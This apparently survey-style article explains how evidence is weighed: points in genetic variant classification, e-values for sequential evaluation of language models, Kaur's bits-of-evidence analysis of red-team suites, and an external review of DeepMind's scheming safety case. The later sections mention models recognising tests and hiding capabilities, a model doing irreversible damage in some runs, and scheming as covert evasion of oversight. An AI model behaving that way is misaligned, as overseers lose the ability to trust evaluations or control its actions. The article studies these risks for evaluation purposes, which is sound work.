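Points are easier to compare than forensic ratios because laboratories always ask the same kind of question, whether a variant causes a given disease. Laboratories can also measure different kinds of evidence against the same public collection of known variants. Four points from a laboratory test and four from a prediction program should therefore change the odds by the same factor, if both have been calibrated to the same ratios.

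That condition does not always hold. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* calibrates another program with the 10% prior and the ratio of 350, whereas Pejaver and colleagues used 4.41% and 1,124. A score with a likelihood ratio of 20 is "strong" evidence, worth four points, under the first pair of values, but "moderate" evidence, worth two points, under the second.

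The classes depend on the prior even when the points are correct. Six points, each multiplying the odds by 2.08, give a probability of 90% from a prior of 10%, but 79% from a prior of 4.41% and 45% from a prior of 1%. Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026), in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, note that variants found in people without symptoms generally have a lower prior probability of being pathogenic. Yet Richards and colleagues wanted each variant to have one classification, whichever patient it came from. A laboratory that reports the points as well as the class lets doctors see how much the conclusion depends on the standard prior.

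Priors and score thresholds can also differ between genes. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* tests thresholds for individual genes. Pejaver and colleagues also support gene-specific thresholds where there are enough data, but often there are not. Their ClinVar set had about six variants per gene, and each window needed 100 variants.

Adding points also assumes that the items of evidence are independent, given the variant's true status. But a program may score a variant as harmful partly because it lies in a critical region, which is also a separate criterion. If both criteria count as moderate evidence, they total four points, a likelihood ratio of 18.7. If the region adds no information beyond the prediction, the correct ratio is 4.33. Pejaver and colleagues limit the two criteria to a combined four points, which prevents larger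 totals but still allows the overcount in this example. They also tell laboratories to choose one program before seeing any scores, so that they can't search for the most convincing prediction.

The draft revision uses such limits more widely. In an example from ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, observations of affected people add up to 5.5 points but are capped at 5. Such a cap is a sensible precaution, but it makes the total a cautious score rather than an exact weight of evidence.

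Circularity is harder to remove. Laboratories use prediction programs to classify variants, and researchers then use those classifications in ClinVar to calibrate the programs. Suppose ten of the 80 "pathogenic" variants in the earlier window are really benign, and laboratories misjudged them because of their high scores. The correct ratio is then 4.7 instead of 8, and the grade falls from "moderate" to "supporting". Excluding the variants used to train a program does not prevent this, and newer ClinVar entries can contain the same error. Pejaver and colleagues want ClinVar to record which program and score contributed to each classification, so that future tests can leave those variants out.

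## E-values, which measure evidence as winnings in a bet

A likelihood ratio shows how far to move the odds, so the conclusion still depends on the prior odds. The e-value, a newer measure of evidence, needs no prior odds. It is the money a gambler holds after staking 1 against a null hypothesis, in a game that is fair or unfavourable to the gambler if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value of 20 means that the gambler turned 1 into 20.

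An e-value is the value of a statistic that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A gambler betting against the null hypothesis can therefore lose no more than the stake, and can't profit on average if the hypothesis is true.

### Likelihood ratios and Bayes factors as bets

In the ten-item test, the null hypothesis is that the model is incapable and passes 20% of items. If a gambler stakes all their money on each item, the item's likelihood ratio multiplies that money by 4 after a pass and by 1/4 after a failure. Seven passes and three failures turn a stake of 1 into 256. By Turing's theorem, the average multiplier is 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so the game is fair.

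By the theorem, every likelihood ratio and every Bayes factor against an exact null hypothesis is an e-value. *Rescaled Bayes factors* (Dickhaus, 2024) shows that a Bayes factor against a composite null hypothesis, one that allows several possibilities, may not be an e-value.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model's accuracy on two-choice questions is 50% or less, the alternative is that it is higher, and all accuracies within each hypothesis are equally plausible. The average accuracy is 25% under the null hypothesis and 75% under the alternative, so one correct answer gives a Bayes factor of 3 and one wrong answer gives 1/3. If the model's accuracy is exactly 50%, which the null hypothesis allows, the average Bayes factor is 1.67, so the gambler would profit on average from betting against a true hypothesis.

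Dickhaus's remedy is to divide the Bayes factor by the largest average it can have under any possibility in the null hypothesis. That divisor is 1.67 here, so a correct answer now has an e-value of 1.8 and a wrong one 0.2. The divisor can grow with the length of the test. For ten questions it is 6.8, so a score of 8 has a Bayes factor of 30 but an e-value of 4.4. Someone who accepts both prior distributions should still multiply the odds by 30. The e-value is lower because its average must not exceed 1 under any possibility in the null hypothesis, whereas the Bayes factor averages over all of them.

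Dickhaus's own example starts from a p-value instead of test scores, and its divisor is about 1.8. The paper also describes comparing the alternative with only the boundary of the null hypothesis, which removes the need for a divisor in many one-sided problems. In the example above, the boundary is an accuracy of 50%, and the two answers are worth 1.5 and 0.5.

### The limit on lucky winnings

If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value of *k* or more has a probability of at most 1/*k*. The proof takes three steps:

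1. Let *p* be the probability that the e-value is *k* or more.
2. Those outcomes contribute at least *k* × *p* to the average e-value, and the other outcomes cannot contribute less than zero.
3. The average is at most 1, so *k* × *p* is at most 1, and *p* is at most 1/*k*.

Morton used this limit for linkage tests. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) states Ville's inequality for e-values, which extends the limit to a gambler who keeps playing and checks their money after every round. The probability of ever reaching *k* is still at most 1/*k*, because no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average, and "stop on reaching *k*" is a stopping rule.

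Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking a p-value as data arrive is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. Evaluators who test at the 5% level can instead check an e-value for as long as they like and reject the null hypothesis if it reaches 20.

The drawback of e-values is that they are conservative. An e-value *e* can be converted to a p-value of 1/*e* (or 1, if *e* is below 1). Seven passes in ten therefore give a p-value of 0.0039, whereas the exact probability that an incapable model scores 7 or more is 0.00086.

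### A bet on two models

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, bet on whether a larger language model is more accurate than a smaller one. Both models answer the same questions. The null hypothesis is that the larger model's accuracy is no higher than the smaller one's. The gambler stakes a quarter of their money on each question, gaining 25% if only the larger model is right and losing 25% if only the smaller one is. When both are right or both are wrong, nothing changes. An invented run of eight questions might go as follows:

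| Question | Larger model | Smaller model | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | right | right | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | right | wrong | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 4 | wrong | right | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| 5 | right | wrong | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | 1 | 1.46 |
| 7 | right | wrong | 1.25 | 1.83 |
| 8 | right | wrong | 1.25 | 2.29 |

If the null hypothesis is true, wins are no more likely than losses, so the average multiplier is at most 1 for every pair of accuracies consistent with that hypothesis. The e-value of 2.29 is weak evidence. Reaching 20 would take fourteen wins without a loss.

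Dubey and Huo add a correction because they draw questions from a fixed set without replacement. When the larger model is ahead, the null hypothesis implies that it will do worse than the smaller one on the remaining questions, so each further win raises the e-value slightly more. Once its lead exceeds the number of questions left, the null hypothesis is impossible and the e-value is infinite.

### What an e-value of 20 means

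The 1/*k* limit gives e-values the same meaning in every problem. If the null hypothesis is true, the e-value will reach 20 at most 5% of the time, whatever the subject and however often the evaluators looked. The scale also has a natural reference point at 1, the original stake.

But the true probability can be much lower than the limit. In one set of simulated cancer trials by Dubey and Huo, a threshold of 20 led to false rejections in about 2% of trials instead of 5%, because a single patient's response multiplied the evidence by five and carried it well past the threshold.

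The e-value also depends on the stake. Suppose that in 100 questions, only the larger model is right on 16, only the smaller on 7, and they do equally well on the rest. The table gives the e-value for different stakes, without the correction for a fixed set. The middle column gives the share of disagreements that the larger model would have to win for that stake to be the best.

| Stake per question | Share of disagreements won | E-value |
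|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 2.2 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 4.7 |
| 39% | 69.5% | 6.1 |
| 50% | 75% | 5.1 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.003 |

Every row uses the same data and null hypothesis. Each e-value is also the likelihood ratio between the share in the middle column and an even split, so choosing a stake means choosing an alternative hypothesis. The gambler does best with a stake of 39% because it corresponds to a share of 70%, and the larger model won 16 of the 23 disagreements, or 70%. The evaluators have to choose the stake before they see the results it applies to, or the game is no longer fair.

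The 1/*k* limit therefore does not give e-values a constant unit of evidence. An e-value of 5 on one suite and 10 on another may differ only because the second suite had a luckier choice of stake. Using the same stake for both would not fix this, because a stake that suits large differences tends to yield smaller e-values for small differences than a better-chosen stake would.

The limit also does not guarantee power, the probability of detecting a false null hypothesis. A gambler who never bets always has an e-value of 1, which is valid but can never reject the null hypothesis. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) choose bets by the Kelly criterion, which maximizes the expected logarithm of the multiplier. When the e-value is a likelihood ratio, this expected logarithm is the expected weight of evidence per question. Using the criterion requires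 guessing how the model will perform, and a bad guess slows the e-value's growth but does not make it invalid.

An e-value below 1 has no general meaning, because it can occur when the null hypothesis is true or when the bet was bad. In the last row of the table, the gambler lost almost everything even though the larger model did better. The e-value of 0.003 is strong evidence against the larger model winning 95% of disagreements, but it isn't evidence that the models are equally accurate.

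Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, set both an upper and a lower threshold for the e-value. Ekekezie tested whether models can settle a disagreement about what a word such as "previous" refers to, using 21 combinations of model and reasoning effort on each of 30 texts. For each of the 630 pairings, the null hypothesis was 50% accuracy, and trials came in batches of 20. Ekekezie rejected the null hypothesis if the e-value reached 20 and declared the pairing "futile" if it fell to 0.05. "Futile" is a sensible label for a reason to stop testing, but it doesn't prove that the model was guessing.

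Ekekezie also says an e-value of 20 means the data are "20 times more consistent with the ...". When the null hypothesis is exact, this is true of the particular alternative behind the bet, but not of the general claim that accuracy differs from 50%.

Evidence for a null hypothesis requires a second bet, against its opposite. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) uses two e-values for each change that a coding agent makes to a live product. One grows if the change probably made things worse, and the other grows if it probably helped. Both can stay near 1 when the data are uninformative. But a second bet cannot provide evidence that two models are exactly equal, because the opposite of equality includes differences too small for any test to detect. Here too, evaluators first have to choose how small a difference must be to count as negligible.

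### Combining e-values

A gambler who reinvests all their money multiplies one e-value by the next. The product is a valid e-value if each bet is fair given everything that happened before it, which is true of independent tests and of a well-designed sequence of questions. If the tests depend on each other in unknown ways, the product may not be valid. Suppose two items in the ten-item test are the same question. If the model is incapable, both e-values are 4 with probability 0.2, and both are 1/4 with probability 0.8. Their product averages 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 3.25, whereas a fair bet would average 1.

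Averaging the two e-values is always safe, because if each is at most 1 on average, so is their mean. In betting terms, this splits the stake between two bets. The evaluators can weight the bets unequally if they fix the weights in advance. According to Dubey and Huo, when the dependence between the e-values is arbitrary, the best rules for combining them are all weighted averages, possibly with some of the stake held back.

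Averaging discards a lot of evidence when the tests are independent. If ten suites each give an e-value of 4, the product is about a million, but the average is 4, the same as for a single suite. Evaluators who suspect that their suites are correlated therefore have to either average and accept the weaker result or find out more about the correlation.

Dubey and Huo looked for a compromise between multiplying and averaging e-values from independent tests. Multiplying works best if every null hypothesis is false, because each test contributes a gain. If only one is false, multiplying works badly because losses on the other tests cancel the gain, and averaging works best. Their method takes a weighted mixture of products over all possible subsets of the tests, from single tests to the whole set.

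They tried it on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the best ending for a short passage. They sorted its questions into ten subjects, such as health and family life, and used 161 from each. They compared GPT-Neo models with about 1.3 billion and 125 million parameters, and the large and medium versions of GPT-2. For each subject, the null hypothesis was that the larger model was no more accurate than the smaller one across all the benchmark's questions in that subject. The larger model's accuracy was higher by an average of 22.8 percentage points for GPT-Neo and 9.0 for GPT-2.

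| Method | Questions per subject to show a lead somewhere, GPT-Neo | The same, GPT-2 | Subjects with a proven lead, GPT-Neo | The same, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 8 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Mixture | 33 | 73 | 10 | 9 |
| Average | 52 | 108 | 10 | 8 |

The product was fastest because the larger model led in every subject. To claim a lead in a particular subject, the researchers required an e-value of 20 against every group of subjects that included it, which limits the chance of any false claim to 5%. Testing each subject separately with a threshold of 200 is the simplest way to get the same protection, but it found only four leads for GPT-2.

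In advertising data where one of ten groups accounted for 74% of the net effect, the product never reached 20. The mixture identified that group after 2.3% of the data.

The GPT-2 comparison also shows how much the stake matters on real data. The mixture found a lead in nine subjects with the planned stake of 25%, in two with a stake of 10%, and in all ten with a stake of 50%.

### Stopping an evaluation early

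To estimate one model's accuracy, evaluators can bet against every possible value at once. For each value *m*, Hsu and Shekhar run a separate bet against the null hypothesis that the model's average accuracy on a benchmark equals *m*. They rule out every value whose bet has reached 20. With 95% probability, the true value is never ruled out, so evaluators can stop as soon as the remaining range is narrow enough.

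*CELEUS* (2026) uses the same idea for error rates. It selects the questions likely to be most informative and fills in the rest with provisional predictions, which it corrects as real results arrive. It reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer graded answers than competing methods. It mainly saves grading, because it still uses the model's outputs on every question.

On synthetic benchmarks of 500 questions, Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing questions uniformly at random was competitive with their adaptive rules and sometimes better. An adaptive rule may give some questions a very small chance of selection. In one of Hsu and Shekhar's two types of bet, a result on such a question must be weighted heavily, so the gambler has to keep every stake small to avoid going into debt.

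*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies e-values to rankings of language models, whose scores vary because their answers change from run to run. The null hypothesis is that model A's expected lead over model B on a fixed benchmark is no larger than a margin chosen in advance.

Betting question by question can produce evidence for a lead that doesn't exist. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and A always beats B on the first and always loses to B on the second, so A has no lead overall. A gambler who stakes 50% on A for the first question and 10% for the second multiplies their money by 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 in every run, and has about 20 times their starting money after ten runs. Staking 50% on both questions would instead multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in every run. Gao and colleagues prove that, for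 their type of bet, the stake on each part of a benchmark must be proportional to that part's weight in the average score.

They compared ten open models on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. After two complete runs, their method had settled 41 of the 45 pairs, while the best competing method with the same guarantee needed six runs. With a margin of zero, the method ranked Granite-4.1-8B above Phi-4. Their scores differed by 0.71 percentage points, so it no longer ranked Granite higher when the margin was one point. The rankings apply only to GSM8K, not to mathematics in general.

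The words used in these evaluations label decisions, whereas Jeffreys used "substantial" and "strong" to label amounts of evidence. Gao and colleagues call a lead "certified" or leave the pair "unresolved", and Zhou and colleagues call an audit inconclusive if neither of its two bets succeeds. Such labels suit a scale that guarantees little more than a limit on false alarms.

### Adaptive audits

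An auditor looking for an AI system's weaknesses chooses each case based on earlier results and stops when satisfied, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test. Zhou and colleagues handle this with two bets, each against a null hypothesis. The first null hypothesis is that the system reaches a required accuracy on every group that makes up at least 5% of cases, so winning this bet shows that the system has a weakness. The second is that the auditor's search will settle on a failing group within a fixed number of cases. Winning the bet against it shows that the system passed this particular audit.

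For the first bet, suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the auditor bets that it is actually 73%. Each error multiplies the auditor's money by 0.27/0.17 = 1.59, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.73/0.83 = 0.88. In a group with an accuracy of 58%, the money would typically reach 20 times its starting amount after about 25 cases. If every group meets the requirement, the auditor can't expect to make a profit, whichever groups they choose.

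The researchers first simulated systems that were weak in chemistry, using questions from the science benchmark GPQA. An auditor that already knew the weak group could expose the weakness in as few as 15 to 25 cases. They then audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 judgments, above the required 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An adaptive auditor that did not know the categories still learned to concentrate on the weak ones. With its most flexible bet, it exposed the failure more often and sooner than any other method except an auditor that knew the weak categories in advance.

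Auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed the simulated weaknesses in chemistry, and many then won the second bet, so the system passed. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing becomes equivalent to having no failing group only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the auditor is sure to eventually find a failing group if there is one. An e-value of 20 for passing a weak audit is strong evidence that the audit found no lasting failure, but it may be almost no evidence that the system has none.

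## Red-team results measured in bits across eight evaluation suites

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model misbehave. When hundreds of attempts produce no harmful response, developers often cite this as evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many bits of evidence such a result provides and applies the calculation to eight evaluation suites.

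Kaur works at the research labs of apisec, a company that sells automated security testing. Kaur favours skilled testing campaigns and independent evaluators over ever larger benchmarks, a conclusion that suits such a company. But readers can recompute the results, because the formulas are short and the code is public. Kaur assumes the harm rates, so they are harder to check.

### A clean result on 520 prompts

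Kaur compares two exact hypotheses about a model's harm rate, the probability that a prompt draws a harmful response. The rate is *p* if the risk is elevated and half of *p* if the risk is acceptable. Kaur chose one half because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction in harm.

If the *n* prompts are independent, the weight of a clean result follows in three steps:

1. A single response is harmless with probability 1 − *p* at the higher rate and 1 − *p*/2 at the lower rate.
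2. All *n* responses are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ at the higher rate and (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ at the lower rate.
3. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate is therefore [(1 − *p*/2)/(1 − *p*)]ⁿ, and its base-2 logarithm is the weight of evidence in bits.

When *p* is small, the weight is about 0.72 × *n* × *p* bits. The table applies the exact formula to AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 harmful requests.

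| Higher rate *p* | Clean results at rate *p* | Clean results at half of *p* | Likelihood ratio for the lower rate | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.54% | 7.4% | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| 0.5% | 7.4% | 27.2% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 1.03 | 0.04 |

A clean result is weak evidence about rare harms because both kinds of model would probably produce one.

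The number of bits also depends on the choice of 0.5% as the lower rate. If the lower rate were 0.1%, the same clean result would provide 6.8 bits of evidence, and if it were zero, 7.5 bits. Even a model with a harm rate of 0.5% would produce a clean result only 7.4% of the time, so a clean result may mean that the true rate is below both of the rates compared.

### When one harmful response outweighs a clean result

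Suppose that one of the 520 responses is harmful. That response doubles the odds on the higher rate, and the 519 harmless ones lower them again. The likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate is:

2 × [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

If *p* is 0.01%, the harmless responses barely affect the ratio, which is 1.95, or 0.96 bits. This is about 26 times the weight of a clean result. The gap narrows as *p* rises, and the single harmful response and a clean result have equal weight when *p* is about ln 2/*n*, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.0007% for 100,000.

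Kaur emphasizes that when *p* is 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful response. This could mislead readers, because both results then favour the lower rate. Over 520 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 1% gives 5.2 harmful responses on average, and a model with half that rate gives 2.6. One harmful response is fewer than either hypothesis predicts, and it takes four to favour the higher rate. Kaur does explain that a single harmful response carries no evidence when *p* is about 0.27%, which is twice the crossing rate, and favours the lower rate when *p* is above that.

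Evaluators may instead want to know whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all. A clean result is only weak evidence that it can't, since a model that can may do so only rarely. In one case from *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a frontier model did irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs of the same task, so a single run would have shown no damage 84% of the time.

A reproduced failure is much stronger evidence of capability. If the procedure has a false-positive probability of 1%, the failure has a likelihood ratio of about 100, or 6.6 bits. Kaur warns that it is invalid to call this 18 times as strong as the 0.4 bits from a clean result at a rate of 0.1%, because the 6.6 bits concern whether the model is capable of the harm and the 0.4 bits concern how often the harm occurs.

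### The evidential ceiling

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. With 520 prompts and a *p* of 1%, the ceiling is 3.8 bits in favour of the lower rate, reached by a clean result, and 520 bits in favour of the higher rate, reached if all 520 responses are harmful. Relabelling or averaging the results afterwards cannot raise either ceiling.

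Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible benchmark. At that size, a clean result would at least halve the odds on the higher rate only if *p* is at least 0.0014%, or about 1 in 72,000. If *p* is 0.001%, a clean result would be worth only 0.7 bits. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks for harms this rare and should rely on other evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is below the limit, because the true rates are mostly unknown.

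The limit depends on the budget, and 100,000 is not a hard maximum. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used automated graders to audit a sample of about 700,000 items of real ChatGPT traffic. A benchmark of that size would lower Kaur's limit to about 1 in 500,000. However, Williams and colleagues accept that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear among 1 million.

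Kaur's limit applies only to tests that count harmful responses in independent trials, and other methods may need fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from an altered version of a model that gives harmful responses more often. They weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so each weight is a likelihood ratio. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful response. Their estimates are for individual prompts, and rewording a prompt could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so evaluators would still need many prompts to estimate an overall rate.

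*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates across prompts instead. It uses the riskiest 1% and 0.1% of 1,000 prompts to predict how risky the worst of 100,000 prompts would be. Kaur considers the most important open question to be whether better search methods can get past the limit.

### A threshold from costs and prior odds

Instead of using verbal labels, Kaur calculates how strong the evidence must be from the prior odds and the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *L* be the cost of releasing a model with the higher harm rate, divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a model with the lower one. Releasing the model is the cheaper choice on average if:

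P(higher rate | data) × *L* ≤ P(lower rate | data)

The posterior odds on the higher rate must therefore be at most 1/*L*. A clean result divides the prior odds by its likelihood ratio, so the decision rule becomes:

required likelihood ratio = *L* × prior odds on the higher rate

Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds. The required ratio is 100, or 6.6 bits. When *p* is 1%, a clean result on AdvBench has a ratio of only 13.7, which leaves a 6.8% probability that the model has the higher rate. If a delay costs 1 unit, releasing the model has an expected cost of 6.8 units and delaying it has an expected cost of 0.93, so the regulator should delay. To justify a release, the regulator would need this many clean responses:

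| Higher rate *p* | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

A second regulator, with the same costs but prior odds of 1 to 10, would need a ratio of only 10. The clean result on AdvBench would be enough for this regulator to release the model but not for the first, even though the result is "strong" on Jeffreys's scale for both.

Choosing the cost ratio and the prior odds may take as much judgement as choosing a verbal label, but a reader who disagrees can substitute other values. The rule also treats the lower harm rate as safe enough for release, though half of an unacceptable rate might still be unacceptable.

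Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, avoid prior odds by using a significance test. They set a maximum acceptable rate and test whether the model's true rate is below it. They applied this test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power to support the policy claims attached to them.

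### Success rates and reference models

A team of testers who adapt to a model's replies may find harms that a fixed list of prompts would miss. Kaur extends the formula to such campaigns by defining two elicitation rates, the probability that a campaign provokes harm if the model's risk is elevated (*q*₁) and the same probability if the risk is acceptable (*q*₀). A campaign that fails to provoke harm gives log₂[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)] bits of evidence for acceptable risk, and one that provokes harm gives log₂(*q*₁/*q*₀) bits of evidence for elevated risk.

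The table uses Kaur's illustrative rates:

| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Bits from a failed campaign | Bits from a successful campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

All three campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models, but only the first separates them well from safe ones. If safe models yield just as often, neither success nor failure is evidence of anything. One failed campaign of the first kind is worth about as much as 4,400 clean responses to a fixed set of prompts with a *p* of 0.1%. Five failed campaigns of the second kind are worth 2.92 bits, slightly less than one of the first. (A caption in Kaur's paper wrongly describes these last two figures, 3.17 and 2.92, as two orders of magnitude apart.)

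These calculations follow Kaur's rule that a whole campaign is one trial. If testers send a hundred prompts, each based on the previous reply, counting them as a hundred trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside team spent about 74 hours on cybersecurity tasks and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from the model alone. Those requests count as far fewer than 6,500 trials.

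Evaluators can weigh such a failure only if they know how often the same testers succeed against a reference model known to have the capability. Suppose the testers never provoke harm from a safe model. A failure against a new model then provides 3.3 bits of evidence if they succeed against the reference model 90% of the time, but only 0.3 bits if they succeed 20% of the time. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the success rate. The success rate against safe models is even harder to estimate, but evaluators can use an upper limit on it to calculate a cautious figure for the evidence.

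The new model may also behave differently from the reference model if it recognises the test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real traffic, it classified at least 98.9% of records from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test could hide a capability, and repeating the test would not solve this. If one capable model in ten always hid its ability during tests, even an unlimited number of failed campaigns could provide no more than about 3.3 bits of evidence against the capability, because at least 10% of capable models would show no sign of it in any campaign.

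### The audit of eight suites

Kaur's audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the same harm rates for every suite. Kaur first tested whether a suite could detect that one model has half the harm rate of another, simulating the comparison 8,000 times for each suite and set of rates. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, power ranged from 14.9% for the smallest suite to 59.3% for the largest, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. With rates of 8% and 4%, half of the suites had adequate power.

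Ruling out a high harm rate in a single model takes fewer prompts. With 299 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of a clean result, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. For a harm rate of 0.1%, meeting the same standard takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any suite has.

The table gives figures for five of the suites, calculated from Kaur's formulas:

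| Suite | Prompts | Bits from a clean result, *p* = 1% | Bits from a clean result, *p* = 0.1% | Chance of a clean result at a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 59% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 15.3 | 1.5 | 12% |

These figures treat the prompts as independent, although many suites contain groups of similar prompts, which provide less evidence.

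Kaur cautions that the suites measure different things. XSTest measures how often a model wrongly refuses its 250 safe prompts, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. A perfect score on XSTest could therefore provide 1.8 bits of evidence about unnecessary refusals but none about harmful responses. Kaur defends putting the suites on one axis because developers cite all of them to support the same kind of claim about deployment. That is a reason to audit them together, but an over-refusal score is still not evidence about harm.

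A clean result also gives an upper limit on the harm rate without assuming a value of *p*. After 520 clean responses, the limit is 0.57% with 95% confidence, or about 1 in 174. After 2,100, it is 0.14%.

### What the bits make comparable

Since the audit assumes the same harm rates for every suite, it ranks the suites only by length. Evaluators can use the bits to compare fairly how much a clean result could establish if each suite tested the same pair of harm rates. They can also work out before a test whether it is long enough for the claim they hope to make.

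The formula gives a result in bits even when the definition of harm is meaningless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a rule that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". With an assumed *p* of 1%, 520 responses without the word would still give 3.8 bits of evidence, but only about how often the word appears. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. The same conditions apply to bits calculated from those rates.

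Even sensible scoring rules can give different results. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) shows that changing the evaluator can significantly change the reported attack success rate, even when the attacks and the model's responses stay the same. The rate also depends on how developers deploy the model. Anthropic's system card reports a harm rate for Claude Fable 5.1 of about 5.3% on harmful requests without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and about 0.5% with the system prompt used on Anthropic's website.

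The choice of prompts can matter even more. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's rate of disallowed self-harm content at 1.3% on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, and at 3.7 per 100,000 turns in real traffic. With these rates as *p*, a clean result on 520 prompts is worth 4.9 bits at the first rate and 0.014 bits at the second. Kaur's assumed rate of 1% is plausible for difficult prompts, but it is 9 to 270 times the rates that Williams and colleagues found in real traffic for nine kinds of disallowed content.

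Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. On two similarity measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. The users were mostly asking ordinary questions, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. But without a known relation between the test prompts and real use, a clean result sets no limit on the harm rate after release.

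Reporting the number of prompts would at least let readers calculate the evidence. For example, Anthropic's table of child-safety results lists a 100% harmless response rate for Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests, but not the number of prompts. With a *p* of 1%, a perfect score would provide 0.7 bits of evidence from 100 independent prompts and 73 bits from 10,000.

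## Verbal grades without numbers in a review of an AI safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear energy already rely on them. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in April 2026 outside reviewers graded how strongly the test results supported it. They gave their grades only in words, without numbers like the bits that Kaur calculates for clean results from a formula and assumed harm rates.

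### DeepMind's argument

The safety case concerns scheming, which Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, define as knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two capabilities. One is stealth, the ability to get around oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, the ability to reason about itself and its deployment.
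2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these capabilities.

The evidence for the second step comes from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Phuong and colleagues found no concerning level of either capability in the models they tested. They conclude that a model that doesn't succeed on these tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on the review they describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. Their grades apply to an older model. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) separately assesses the risk of losing control of that newer model.

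### The test and the five grades

For each claim, Barrett and colleagues asked whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. A likelihood ratio answers the same question with a number. They chose instead from five grades:

- strong confirmation
- moderate confirmation
- weak confirmation
- mixed or neutral
- disconfirmation

They gave no ranges of ratios for these words. Three grades cover the evidence for a claim, but a single grade covers all evidence against it, as on Jeffreys's scale. The grades describe how strong the evidence is, not how probable the claim is.

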